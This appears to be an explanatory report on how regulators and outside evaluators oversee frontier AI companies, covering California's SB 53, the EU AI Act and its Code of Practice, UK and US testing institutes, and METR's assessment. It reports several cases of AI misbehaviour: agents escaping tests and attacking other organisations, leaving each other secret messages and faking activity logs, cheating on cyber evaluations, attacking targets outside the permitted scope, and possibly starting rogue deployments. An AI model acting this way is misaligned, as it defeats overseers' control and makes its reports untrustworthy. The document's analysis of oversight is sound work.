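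The closest real case came in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents escaped from a test of their hacking abilities and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. Arnold and Llerena applied the same four clauses that month and concluded that the law arguably did not require a report. They thought the test exception might not protect OpenAI, because the company had designed the test to elicit hacking, not deception. But they doubted that the episode showed enough added catastrophic risk, and nobody outside OpenAI knew whether the agents had tried to hide their actions.

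On 10 August, a Cal OES official, Jonathan Snow, told a state hearing that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting. According to Mission Local, outside investigators reported later that month that the agents had left one another secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs. These findings strengthened the case that the agents had been deceptive. Snow's conclusion may still be right, because the attack would also have to meet the condition about catastrophic risk, but the sequence shows that the definition is flawed, because a company's duty to report can depend on facts that outsiders would learn only from a report.

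A spokesperson for Cal OES said that the law "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". That is reasonable, since an agency that received reports of every minor security lapse would struggle to find the serious ones. But SB 53 requires so little in each report that a wider definition of a reportable incident would add little work for companies. Arnold and Llerena suggest limiting more burdensome disclosures to today's narrow categories, and requiring short reports of events that are unexpected, reveal advanced abilities in dangerous fields or expose a security failure.

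After the attack, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it had previously opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* quotes the proposal, which would require companies to monitor models in training or evaluation for conduct that could bypass a third party's security and compromise its confidential information. Our hypothetical agent fits that description well. But the quoted passage is about monitoring, and a company could detect every such break-in without telling anyone. Outsiders would benefit only if the amendment also required the company to report what it found.

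### The first year of reports

There appears to be no public count of the incident reports or internal-use summaries that Cal OES received in 2026, so outsiders can't tell whether companies had no reportable incidents or failed to report them. Even Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the State Assembly's privacy and consumer protection committee, said at the August hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53".

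Her remark shows that the confidential reports had by then done little to inform the people who oversee the law. It is not evidence that companies broke the law. Anyone can check whether a company has published a framework, but the confidential duties leave no public trace. Mission Local adds that SB 53 did not cover the other break-ins by AI agents that became public over the summer, including incidents at Anthropic and Meta. When California sued OpenAI in November over the Hugging Face attack, it alleged a public nuisance and unfair business practices, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026).

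### New York, Illinois and California's audit laws

Other states have mostly copied SB 53 and added to it. The newer laws differ mainly in how quickly developers must report an incident to the state and whether an independent party examines the company. In *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that generally favours light regulation, calls mandated transparency the right starting point because AI changes faster than detailed rules can.

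| Law | Timing | Main provisions |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | In force since 1 January 2026 | Published frameworks and transparency reports; incident reports within 15 days; confidential summaries of internal-use risk |
| New York RAISE Act | In force from 1 January 2027 | Similar publication duties; incident reports within 72 hours; a dedicated state oversight office; penalties of up to $3 million for repeat violations |
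| Illinois SB 315 | Audits from 2028 | The same definition of a critical safety incident; annual independent audits |
| California SB 813 | Signed September 2026 | A framework for independent organisations that assess AI systems for safety |
| California AB 1405 | Signed September 2026 | A state registry of AI auditors, with standards for their independence and integrity |

New York's RAISE Act was tougher when the legislature passed it in June 2025. That version would have barred the release of models that posed certain risks (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December with amendments that brought it closer to California's SB 53, according to Gluck's *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act* (2026). The most important remaining difference is probably New York's oversight office, which sits in the Department of Financial Services and can write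 further rules without waiting for the legislature. New York's 72-hour reporting deadline will be less useful than it sounds, because California, New York and Illinois all define a critical safety incident identically, as Arnold and Llerena note. A company that does not have to report a break-in to California therefore does not have to report it to New York either.

Illinois goes further on verification. KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026) describes the state's SB 315 as the first law in the country to require third-party safety auditors. An auditor can look for what a company left out of its reports. How much the audits reveal will depend on what the auditors can see and who reads their findings. The first audits are more than a year away.

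California's two new laws deal with the supply of auditors. Setting standards for auditors makes sense, because requiring independent audits does little good if companies can hire a friendly firm with no relevant skills. But a registry of auditors does not by itself require any company to be audited. In September, Newsom ordered state agencies to speed up work on both laws and convened experts to recommend further changes. Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) reports that on 18 November he proposed mandatory independent testing throughout training, development and deployment, wider incident reporting, and power for the state to order a dangerous model shut down immediately. These recommendations, which would restore much of what Newsom vetoed in 2024, do not yet bind companies.

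### From federal reporting to voluntary promises

The federal government once had its own reporting rule, which in one respect reached further than SB 53. President Joe Biden's Executive Order 14110, of October 2023, relied on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law that gives the president powers over industry for national defence. The reporting rule applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, the threshold California later adopted, and to models trained mainly on biological sequence data with more than 10²³. Their developers had to tell the Commerce Department about training under way or planned, who held the weights, how the company protected them, and how the models performed in safety tests. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report the clusters' locations and computing power.

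In September 2024 the department proposed making this a quarterly duty covering plans for the following six months. President Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, before the department had finalised the rule. SB 53 replaced some of what the government lost, but it does not require companies to give notice of an upcoming training run. California may therefore hear nothing about even the most capable model in the world until the company training it assesses the risks of using it internally, releases it or has a reportable incident.

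The present administration prefers voluntary commitments. On 29 September 2026, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). Trump called it "morally binding", but NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) notes that nobody can enforce it in court. An external auditor could learn more about a company than any document filed under SB 53 reveals. But going back on the accord, for example by dismissing the auditor or withholding the findings, would not in itself break any law.

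The administration argues for self-policing on the grounds that regulation would slow American companies down and that separate rules in every state would make matters worse. According to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, the federal government is so concerned about the chilling effects of overregulation that it has actively opposed state laws on frontier AI. The argument has some force against laws that restrict what companies may build, but it is weaker against reporting duties, since SB 53 gives California no power to block a release and lets companies submit system cards they would have written anyway. The complaint about conflicting state rules also doesn't fit the California and New York laws very well. In *With the RAISE Act, New York Aligns With California*, Phillips-Robins and Singer (2026) find "minor but meaningful" differences between the two laws but consider their convergence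 more important.

Federal attempts to override state AI laws have so far failed or fallen short. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on such laws from a budget bill. On 11 December 2025 Trump issued an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so SB 53 took effect three weeks later. Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026) reports that Wiener called it "absurd" for the federal government to pass no rules and also tell the states to pass none. Some supporters of regulation also prefer national rules. Ro Khanna, a Democratic congressman who opposed SB 1047, told Mission Local that he still considers the federal level the better place to regulate AI.

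Congress has not yet enacted such reporting rules, and the FRONTIER Act is still a bill. Under SB 53, if the federal government adopts an incident-reporting standard at least as strict as California's, Cal OES can let companies comply with that standard instead, even if California then receives no reports.

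## What can the European Union demand to see?

The European Union's AI Act lets a regulator demand information from developers, while California's SB 53 mostly leaves the state waiting for companies to send it. The European Commission, the EU's executive, can require documents from a developer, test its models, order a model off the European market and fine the company. Its AI Office does this work. The Commission gained these powers only on 2 August 2026, and by early December it had used just the mildest, asking questions.

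### Which models the strictest rules cover

The Act's strictest duties apply to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning risks specific to the most advanced models that could significantly affect the European market. According to Commission guidelines reproduced by PPC Land (2025), the law presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The Commission can add other models, and a company can argue that its model doesn't belong. Unlike California's law, the Act has no revenue test.

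The threshold is now rather low. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported in April that tens of models would probably cross it within months. Experts and EU governments had urged an update, but the Commission hadn't committed to one. The independent experts who led the drafting of the EU's safety code for these models expected the rules to apply to only about 5 to 15 companies. Their statement in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* cites estimates that hundreds of models could cross the threshold within a few years. A low threshold makes it harder to train a powerful model unnoticed, but it also forces the AI Office to spend time on models that are far from the frontier.

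A company must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model reaching the threshold, or of learning that it will, according to the European Commission's *Article 52* page. Developers plan large training runs in advance, so the notice can be due before training ends. The notice must include an estimate of the computing power and the method of calculation, according to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*. The Commission should therefore hear about large training runs that California might not hear about.

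### Do the duties begin before release?

Under the Commission's guidelines, a model's life begins at the start of its large pre-training run. According to the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), a company generally places a model on the market when it builds the model into its own system and puts that system into service. The exception for purely internal processes doesn't cover models with systemic risk. On this reading, the Act could apply to a flagship model that only employees use.

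However, the Act exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. This exemption became important after AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic broke out of tests in the summer of 2026 and attacked other organisations. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* quotes a Commission official who said the Commission would not apply the rules during testing, but that the Act does apply if a model escapes and affects the EU market. *AI must remain under human direction* (Constantin, 2026) notes that some lawyers dispute that the Act applies even then.

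The official's position is a sensible way to respond to a break-in, but it does little to prevent one. Two companies could run equally careless tests, and only the one whose agents happened to reach a European target would be held accountable.

### What companies send to the AI Office

The Act states its safety duties in general terms, and a Code of Practice published in July 2025 describes one way to meet them. Latham & Watkins' *EU AI Act* (2025) calls the Code a voluntary tool, with chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter applies only to models with systemic risk.

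Companies that sign the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI must write a safety framework and give the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days of approving it. Most of the contents resemble what California requires in its frameworks, but the company must also forecast when it expects to have a model that reaches a higher risk level, as defined in its framework, than any it has now. The forecast can be a range of dates or a set of probabilities.

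The company must also submit a Model Report by the time it puts a model on the market. The report must include:

- how the model works and how the company trained it
- how people have used the model and will probably use it, "including its use in the development, oversight, and/or evaluation of models"
- why the company considers the risks acceptable, and what would change its mind
- all test results relevant to those risks, how it ran each test, and at least five randomly chosen examples of the model's inputs and outputs from each
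- how it plans to develop the model over the next six months, and how its more advanced models may differ

This is much more than most system cards contain. The random examples are particularly useful because a regulator can see whether the model's answers were real attempts at the task and whether the scoring made sense. The company can't redact the report unless its own country's national security laws require it to. It must normally update the report on its most capable models every six months.

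The second item, from Measure 7.1 of the Code, covers a model's part in building its successor. The company only has to provide "a description". Charnock and colleagues point out that the Code doesn't specify what information about internal deployment a company must disclose, so a few bland sentences about coding and research might be enough. The description also comes late. Employees may have used the model for months before it goes on the market, and a company acting in good faith can deliver the full report up to 15 business days after the release. It has to send an interim report first, but that report doesn't need to cover how people use the model.

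### Incident reports

The Code sets a deadline for the first report of a serious incident according to the type of harm:

| Harm that the model led to, directly or indirectly | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including cyberattacks and theft of model weights | 5 days |
| A person's death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights | 15 days |

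The company must then send updates at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that.

California would probably not require the company to report the imaginary coding agent's $2 million break-in. The Code probably would, because its cybersecurity category has no minimum for injuries or damage, though the company's lawyers could dispute whether the break-in was "serious". The company would have five days to report, starting when it learns that its model was involved, so the deadline never arrives if the company doesn't notice what its agents are doing.

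### When a company can skip outside testing

Signatories must have independent external evaluators test a model for each systemic risk, in addition to their own tests. There are two exemptions.

A company can skip outside testing if its new model is "similarly safe or safer" compared with an earlier one that has been through the full process or was on the market before the Code came out. The new model must not score noticeably higher on relevant benchmarks, apart from small gains that don't materially increase the risk. A flagship model that clearly outperforms its predecessors should therefore rarely qualify, but the company makes this comparison itself.

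The other exemption is for companies that look for qualified evaluators early enough and don't find any. A public call that stays open for 20 business days can count as looking. The company must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it judges the model's risks, and explain to the AI Office why it had no outside evaluator.

This could matter a lot, because evaluators are scarce. Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, write that many are small organisations that could easily become financially dependent on the companies they assess. The Code rightly excludes evaluators who are financially dependent on the company, but this makes the pool even smaller. Koivula and Tlaie propose that developers pay into a common fund, which would choose and pay the evaluators. They suggest that each company contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose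 AI, or roughly $10 million to $50 million for the largest companies.

The Code also provides for testing after release. Signatories must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to their most capable models on the market, including versions with the fewest safeguards, unless a model qualifies as similarly safe or safer. They must not retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules, and normally can't delay publication by more than 30 business days.

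### Who signed

*How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and OpenAI among the signatories. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, which matters most here. Meta refused to sign any chapter.

Refusing to sign the Code doesn't exempt Meta from the Act. Meta still has to notify the Commission about its largest models, assess and reduce their risks, and report serious incidents. It also has to find its own way to show that it complies. Christoph notes that companies outside the Code can expect more requests for information and will have to answer in more detail. But the five random examples and the five-day deadline come from the Code, so a company that hasn't signed could argue that something less specific satisfies the law.

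### The Commission's powers and their first use

Christoph describes three powers that the Commission can use in turn. It can request documents and other information. If the answers are insufficient, or if its scientific panel of independent experts raises an alert, it can evaluate the model, with access to the source code if necessary. Finally, it can order a company to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For Alphabet, Google's parent company, 3% would be more than €9 billion, far above California's maximum penalty.

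Before August, AI developers could choose whether to give the Commission access to their models. In May, OpenAI offered access to its GPT-5.5 Cyber model, but Anthropic had made no such offer for Claude Mythos Preview after four or five meetings, according to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI*. Anthropic later offered access to the EU's cybersecurity agency. The Commission can now require access, but it also needs somewhere safe to run the tests, and in September it was still building its own secure test environments, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026).

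The European Commission calls technical dialogues with companies its "first tool of choice" in *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*, and describes formal powers as an option when dialogue falls short. Starting with dialogue makes sense while both sides are still working out what good compliance looks like. Christoph worries that if the dialogues produce only vague assurances, companies will conclude that the AI Office wants to avoid confrontation.

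Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the first formal requests went out on 24 August, three weeks after the powers took effect. Companies in the United States, Europe and Asia received them, but many of the letters had little to do with catastrophic risk. According to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, the Commission sent one set to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data, asking about those summaries and copyright. In a separate set, it asked developers of some of the most advanced models about security, external evaluation and how they monitor models after release.

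On 6 November, the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about the summer's break-ins. In ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said that both companies had filed incident reports but the Commission still had no overall picture, and that it wanted to know how many incidents there had been and which had happened in Europe. The Commission had learned of some cases from the press. Virkkunen added that the companies sometimes don't know what their agents are doing.

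Her account is good evidence that the reporting duty works to some extent, since reports did arrive. It is stronger evidence that a regulator can't assume it has received every incident report it is legally entitled to.

Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported in early December, citing unnamed people, that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. Those people said the break-ins could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research, despite the Act's research exemption. The Commission said only that it had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies.

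### Who gets to read all this

Most of these documents go to the AI Office in confidence. Signatories must publish summaries of their frameworks and Model Reports, but only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks, and they can remove sensitive commercial information and details that would weaken their safeguards. They don't have to publish a summary for a model that counts as similarly safe or safer. The public gets something like a system card, but not the test examples, development plans or incident reports. The EU probably couldn't ask for such detailed reports without keeping them confidential, but this means the public has to rely on the AI Office to read them properly.

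It is doubtful that the AI Office has enough staff. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) put its evaluation unit at 36 people in late July. Virkkunen gave a slightly higher figure in a reply to the European Parliament, quoted in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* (Pisonero Hernández). She said the office employed more than 140 people, including over 40 in its AI safety unit, most of them with technical backgrounds, and that the EU's cybersecurity agency also helped.

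The experts who led the drafting of the safety chapter wanted 100 people in that unit. Christoph cites a report by the research group Pour Demain that recommended at least 160 people by 2030 to supervise general-purpose models. He adds that recent changes to EU law also give the office more AI products to supervise.

Forty people divided among 15 companies is fewer than three per company. That is probably enough to read the reports, but not to rerun many of the tests or look for what a company left out. The drafters also complained in 2025 that the AI Office's specialists were so busy with urgent deadlines that nobody had the job of following frontier development. More staff would not fix that problem by itself.

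## What do government testing institutes see?

The British and American government bodies that test frontier models rely on agreements with developers, which often let them test a model before its release. Unlike the European Commission, they can't order a company to hand over a model.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), part of the government's science and technology department, opened in November 2023. It had begun testing unreleased models by February 2024, two and a half years before the Commission gained its powers. According to Eastern Eye's *UK AI Security Institute Exposes the Most Dangerous Behaviours*, AISI passes its findings to developers so they can improve their safeguards, but doesn't approve or ban models. AISI pays less than industry, but Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, credit it with bringing top technical people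 into government.

Its American counterpart, part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), also began in November 2023, as the US AI Safety Institute. In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Investing News Network's *Trump Admin Strips "Safety" from AI Oversight Institute in Move to Rebrand* reports that the administration also told it to focus on competitiveness and national security. In autumn 2026 it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

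Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) puts the US center's budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of AISI's. In April the government hired a director and fired him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and by November the center still had no permanent leader.

### What the agreements leave to the companies

NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on 5 May 2026. The agreements cover testing before and after release and allow testing in classified environments. CAISI and AISI jointly tested models from Anthropic and OpenAI in 2024, which brings CAISI's known partners to five. AISI works with Meta and all of CAISI's known partners except xAI.

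NIST's announcement doesn't commit a company to submitting any particular model by any particular date. Developers "frequently" remove or reduce a model's safeguards for the center's tests, so they evidently don't always. The announcement also doesn't mention publishing the results.

A newer American process is a little more specific about timing. Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed on 2 June, told national security agencies to develop a classified test of models' cyber capabilities. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models cross the threshold. The government then asks participating developers for up to 30 days' access before releasing such a model to selected "trusted partners". But a developer's employees may already have been using the model for weeks by then, as they had with Claude Mythos Preview.

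The order doesn't make any of this compulsory. Alston & Bird's *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses* notes that the order expressly disclaims authority to require a licence or advance clearance for a model. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the same official sets and applies the standard, with no outside expert to catch errors. Outsiders can't easily judge the process either. The White House finalised its testing framework in August but didn't publish it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

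AISI would need new legislation to compel access, and its lack of that power mattered in September. Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from AISI until US agencies had finished their own reviews. Cavanaugh and Camilleri write that AISI regained access after 17 days. According to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*, ministers never confirmed that AISI had lost access across the board. But AISI said in a letter that, when Mythos 5.1 was released, Anthropic had made clear that no organisation outside the US had access to the model.

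AISI could still examine Claude Fable 5.1, the public version with stronger safeguards, as any customer could. But it lacked a version that would show what the model could do if someone got past those safeguards.

In October the UK's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that AISI was testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. He added that a country relying on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

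### Checking the claims about Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and said it was too dangerous for general release. Few outsiders could try the model, so most could not check whether this was just marketing. AISI had early access and had been testing models' hacking skills since 2023, so it could compare Mythos Preview with earlier models on the same tasks.

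AISI published its results later that month in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. Mythos Preview completed isolated, expert-level hacking exercises 73% of the time, averaged over five runs. No model could complete exercises at this level before April 2025.

AISI also used cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks built for practising attacks. One range, The Last Ones, imitates a small, weakly defended company and takes 32 steps to complete. AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours. Mythos Preview finished it in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model. Mythos Preview failed to finish a second range, Cooling Tower.

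These results support Anthropic's claim that the model was a real advance, but they don't show that it could break into a well-defended company. The simulated networks had no defenders, and the tests didn't penalize the model for setting off alarms. AISI didn't say whether Anthropic's safeguards were on. It also expected the model to score higher with a larger computing budget, so the results are closer to a minimum than a maximum.

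A month later, AISI tested a newer version of the model under the same name. It finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10, according to *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026). With so few attempts, luck could easily explain the rise from 3 to 6 completions of The Last Ones, so the first completion of Cooling Tower is better evidence of progress. The retest also shows that an evaluation applies to the version tested, and that a company can change a model without changing its name.

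### Testing GPT-6 Astra without its safeguards

AISI tested GPT-6 Astra before its release on 3 September, with the filters that block cyberattacks switched off, and published the results on 28 September. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that in simulations the model completed attacks on software outside the permitted targets in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol and zero for GPT-5.5. Astra still did this occasionally after AISI clarified the limits in its instructions.

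AISI's result and OpenAI's claim that Astra is better aligned than Sol can both be true, though they seem to conflict. OpenAI's claim rests partly on internal coding tasks, and a model may behave well on ordinary coding and badly in a hacking exercise. An independent tester like AISI adds evidence from situations the developer didn't choose.

AISI lists simulation awareness as the main weakness of its result, meaning that Astra may have behaved differently because it noticed that the environment was simulated. OpenAI's normal safeguards are also designed to block such attacks. The test therefore revealed a tendency in the model but provided much less evidence about how often customers would encounter it.

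On 1 December AISI reported a second test, in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). Zero Energy is a simulated network with much stronger security than The Last Ones and no planted way in. AISI again disabled the models' cyber safeguards.

| Model | Runs in which it took over the network | Publication of the result |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | After release |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed runs | About three months after release |
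| GPT-6.2 Astra, pre-release version | 12 of 12 | About two weeks after release |

Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that a twelfth run of GPT-6 Astra ended early because of an infrastructure fault. GPT-6.2 Astra's twelve successes in twelve runs don't prove that it always succeeds, since a model with a true success rate of 78% would do the same about one time in twenty. But the difference between the Astra models and Sol is far too large to be due to chance.

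These findings broadly support OpenAI's claim that Astra reached the company's Critical level for cyber capability, a claim customers can't test. They don't fully confirm it, because OpenAI's definition concerns many well-protected systems and AISI tested one small simulated network.

Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists other caveats. A configuration error gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. One standard Windows protection was off for technical reasons, and no human or AI defenders responded to the attack. An official at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, which helped review the network's design, warned against treating the test as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation. The official still called the result a significant step up.

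AISI had expected the test to remain useful for much longer. TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli* quotes AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, as saying that models passed the first time AISI tried them. Once the best models pass every time, a test can no longer show which of them is more capable.

### What the US center publishes

By May 2026 the US center had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on leading models that had not yet been released. That is impressive for an office with its budget, and the center may know more about unreleased American models than any other outsider. But the public sees very little of this work. The Associated Press reported that in August Congress began asking why the center had suddenly stopped publishing its reports on AI systems.

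One of the center's latest evaluations is a joint assessment with AISI of Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. AISI published it in July, after the model's launch. The two bodies found that Kimi K3 trailed the leading closed American models in cyber capability. Because the model is open-weight, testing it doesn't depend on the kind of access that the center's agreements provide.

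The center also contributes to tests that others run. In October the data company Scale AI published DualChem, a set of 600 questions, developed with the center, about chemistry that could be used for good or harm. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* reports that Scale tried the questions on about 30 frontier models. The best got roughly 67% right, and models usually answered even when they recognised that a question could have a harmful use. The benchmark gives government testers a new tool, but the public can't learn from it what they found in any unreleased model.

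Some results should stay secret because findings from classified tests may reveal what the government knows about weapons. But an institute can publish results while keeping its methods secret. AISI regularly publishes scores, run counts and caveats without explaining how to repeat an attack.

### How much can these tests reveal?

Government testers have some advantages that other testers rarely have. They can bring in people with security clearances and specialist knowledge of national security risks. NIST says that experts from across the US government may take part in the center's evaluations. Taxpayers fund government testers, so they don't need contracts from developers to pay their staff. AISI's tests since 2023 also provide a record that a company would struggle to produce, because companies can't usually test rivals' unreleased models.

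But an institute that doesn't need a company's money can still depend on it for access to models, which could make the institute reluctant to embarrass the company. AISI published the unflattering Astra results, which suggests that this pressure hasn't silenced it, though outsiders can't know what it chose not to publish.

Former officials told the Associated Press that the government had asked the US center's staff to report informally to the White House. Some critics fear that the administration could alter or tone down findings to suit the industry. Others think the move could bring the center more influence and money. The public can't tell who is right if the center publishes nothing.

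Even a well-funded and independent tester sees a model for only a short time. It can measure what a particular version does under particular conditions, but those measurements reveal little about how the company trained the model or what employees use it for. In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), AISI acknowledges that risks are now emerging earlier, during development. Its staff have begun to examine more of what happens inside companies, for example by trying to defeat the systems that companies use to monitor agents. These tests show them how well a safeguard works, but fall far short of showing them everything an agent does.

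Cheating by models can also make test results less reliable. In July, AISI reported that every model it examined sometimes tried to cheat on its cyber evaluations by doing something forbidden or out of scope to reach the goal. According to Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol tried this in 12.6% of tests. A high score may therefore overstate the skill being tested, unless the testers read the records closely enough to find the cheating.

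Making a test more realistic can be dangerous. In the summer AISI disclosed that agents in one of its own cyber evaluations had taken unauthorised action against real people and organisations. According to OpenAI, whose model was involved in two of the 19 events, AISI had given the agents live internet access so that they would work under conditions closer to a human attacker's. AISI ran the December tests with the internet off, which is safer but means the tests can't show how a model would use the internet during an attack.

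### What the institutes share

Ten other countries, including France and Japan, have set up similar bodies. Several governments cooperate through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which met in Seoul in July 2026 to work on best practice for evaluations.

As far as outsiders can see, the network's members mostly share testing methods. In a joint exercise in 2025, they worked on how to test AI agents for fraud, leaks of sensitive information and cybersecurity threats. Several institutes, including the American one, also use Inspect, AISI's free program for running evaluations. Shared methods make results easier to compare, and a new institute doesn't have to build everything itself.

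Access to models is harder to share. In April 2024 the UK and US agreed to test models jointly and to share research, staff and model access. But in September 2026 the White House reportedly asked companies to keep new models from AISI. If Britain can't count on access through its closest partner, a smaller institute in a country with no frontier developer has even less reason to expect access.

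## How far can outside evaluators see into a company?

Government institutes mostly test one model at a time. Between 16 February and 16 March 2026, METR, a non-profit evaluator, ran a broader assessment that covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI together. It looked at each company as a whole rather than at a model the company was about to release. METR published the *Frontier Risk Report* on 19 May. Neal & Leroy, the law firm that helped METR negotiate the agreements, says the report is more than 300 pages long and describes it as the first independent work of its kind across the industry.

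### Four companies, one report

Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model, including the raw chain of thought. It also shared non-public information about the model's capabilities, how employees used AI agents, how the company monitored those agents and how fast its technology was advancing. METR then wrote a private report for each company. The companies decided which of their non-public facts METR could disclose, but they had no right to approve the public report. METR sent them a draft a week before publication and made minor edits after hearing their comments.

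METR assessed whether AI agents inside the companies could start a "rogue deployment", meaning a set of agents running on their own without any human knowing about it or permitting it. It organised its evidence under means, motive and opportunity. It used six benchmarks and eight open-ended challenges, one of which was to hack METR's own infrastructure, along with incidents that the companies had reported to it privately. METR concluded that the agents could plausibly have started small rogue deployments, but could not have made them very hard to stop.

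METR took the companies' word for some of its evidence. It relied partly on the assumption that a model's chain of thought reveals what the model is doing, which would be unsafe if a company had trained the model to write presentable reasoning. METR's *Progress Report* (2026), written for its donors, lists among the evidence the companies' statements that they had not intentionally trained the reasoning to look legible. METR ran its own experiments on how misleading the reasoning can be, but those can't show how a company trained a model. METR's outline of the process also doesn't describe any way to search a company's systems for a better model than the one the company provided.

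METR acknowledges that the pilot had other limits and "was not designed to provide robust accountability". A company could leave without public notice at any point before it approved the use of its non-public information, so readers know that four companies finished but not whether any others started. Companies could also redact or anonymise any non-public information about themselves. METR mentioned a redaction only if it judged the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, so some interesting supporting details were removed without a note.

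METR attributes several of these choices to its need for good working relationships with the companies. For the same reason, it was slow to object to redactions, tried not to invite comparisons between companies, and sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor central. METR stands by its conclusions, and the main finding is unflattering. But readers can't reliably use the report to tell which of the four companies is the most careless.

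It was still a clear improvement on earlier practice. OpenAI says it has supported outside tests of unreleased models since GPT-4, released in 2023, but such tests usually took place shortly before a launch. METR had also worked under agreements that required it to submit certain reports to the company for approval. METR tentatively planned a similar exercise for late 2026.

### Reading the deleted passages

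METR has also seen some of the text that Anthropic removes from its reports before publishing them.

In March 2026, METR reviewed Anthropic's sabotage risk report on Claude Opus 4.6, and Anthropic gave it an unredacted version. METR read the 11 February version and then a revised one it received on 3 March. It said it expected Anthropic to update the public version to match the revised one.

In May, METR published its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which covers a section of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. That section assesses the catastrophic risk from Opus 4.6, or a less capable Anthropic model, automating research and development. METR reports that it saw a draft of an internal review and five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version, and that Anthropic answered more than two dozen of its questions. METR tries to indicate wherever its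 conclusions depend on non-public evidence, so that readers can tell which ones they have to take on trust.

Both reviews helped improve the documents, since each led to a second round in which METR considered actual or expected changes to the text. METR has published at least three such reviews, including one of an earlier Anthropic report on sabotage risk in October 2025. But a reviewer who starts from the company's own argument can find a weak step in it much more easily than a fact the company left out of every version.

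### Evaluators move in

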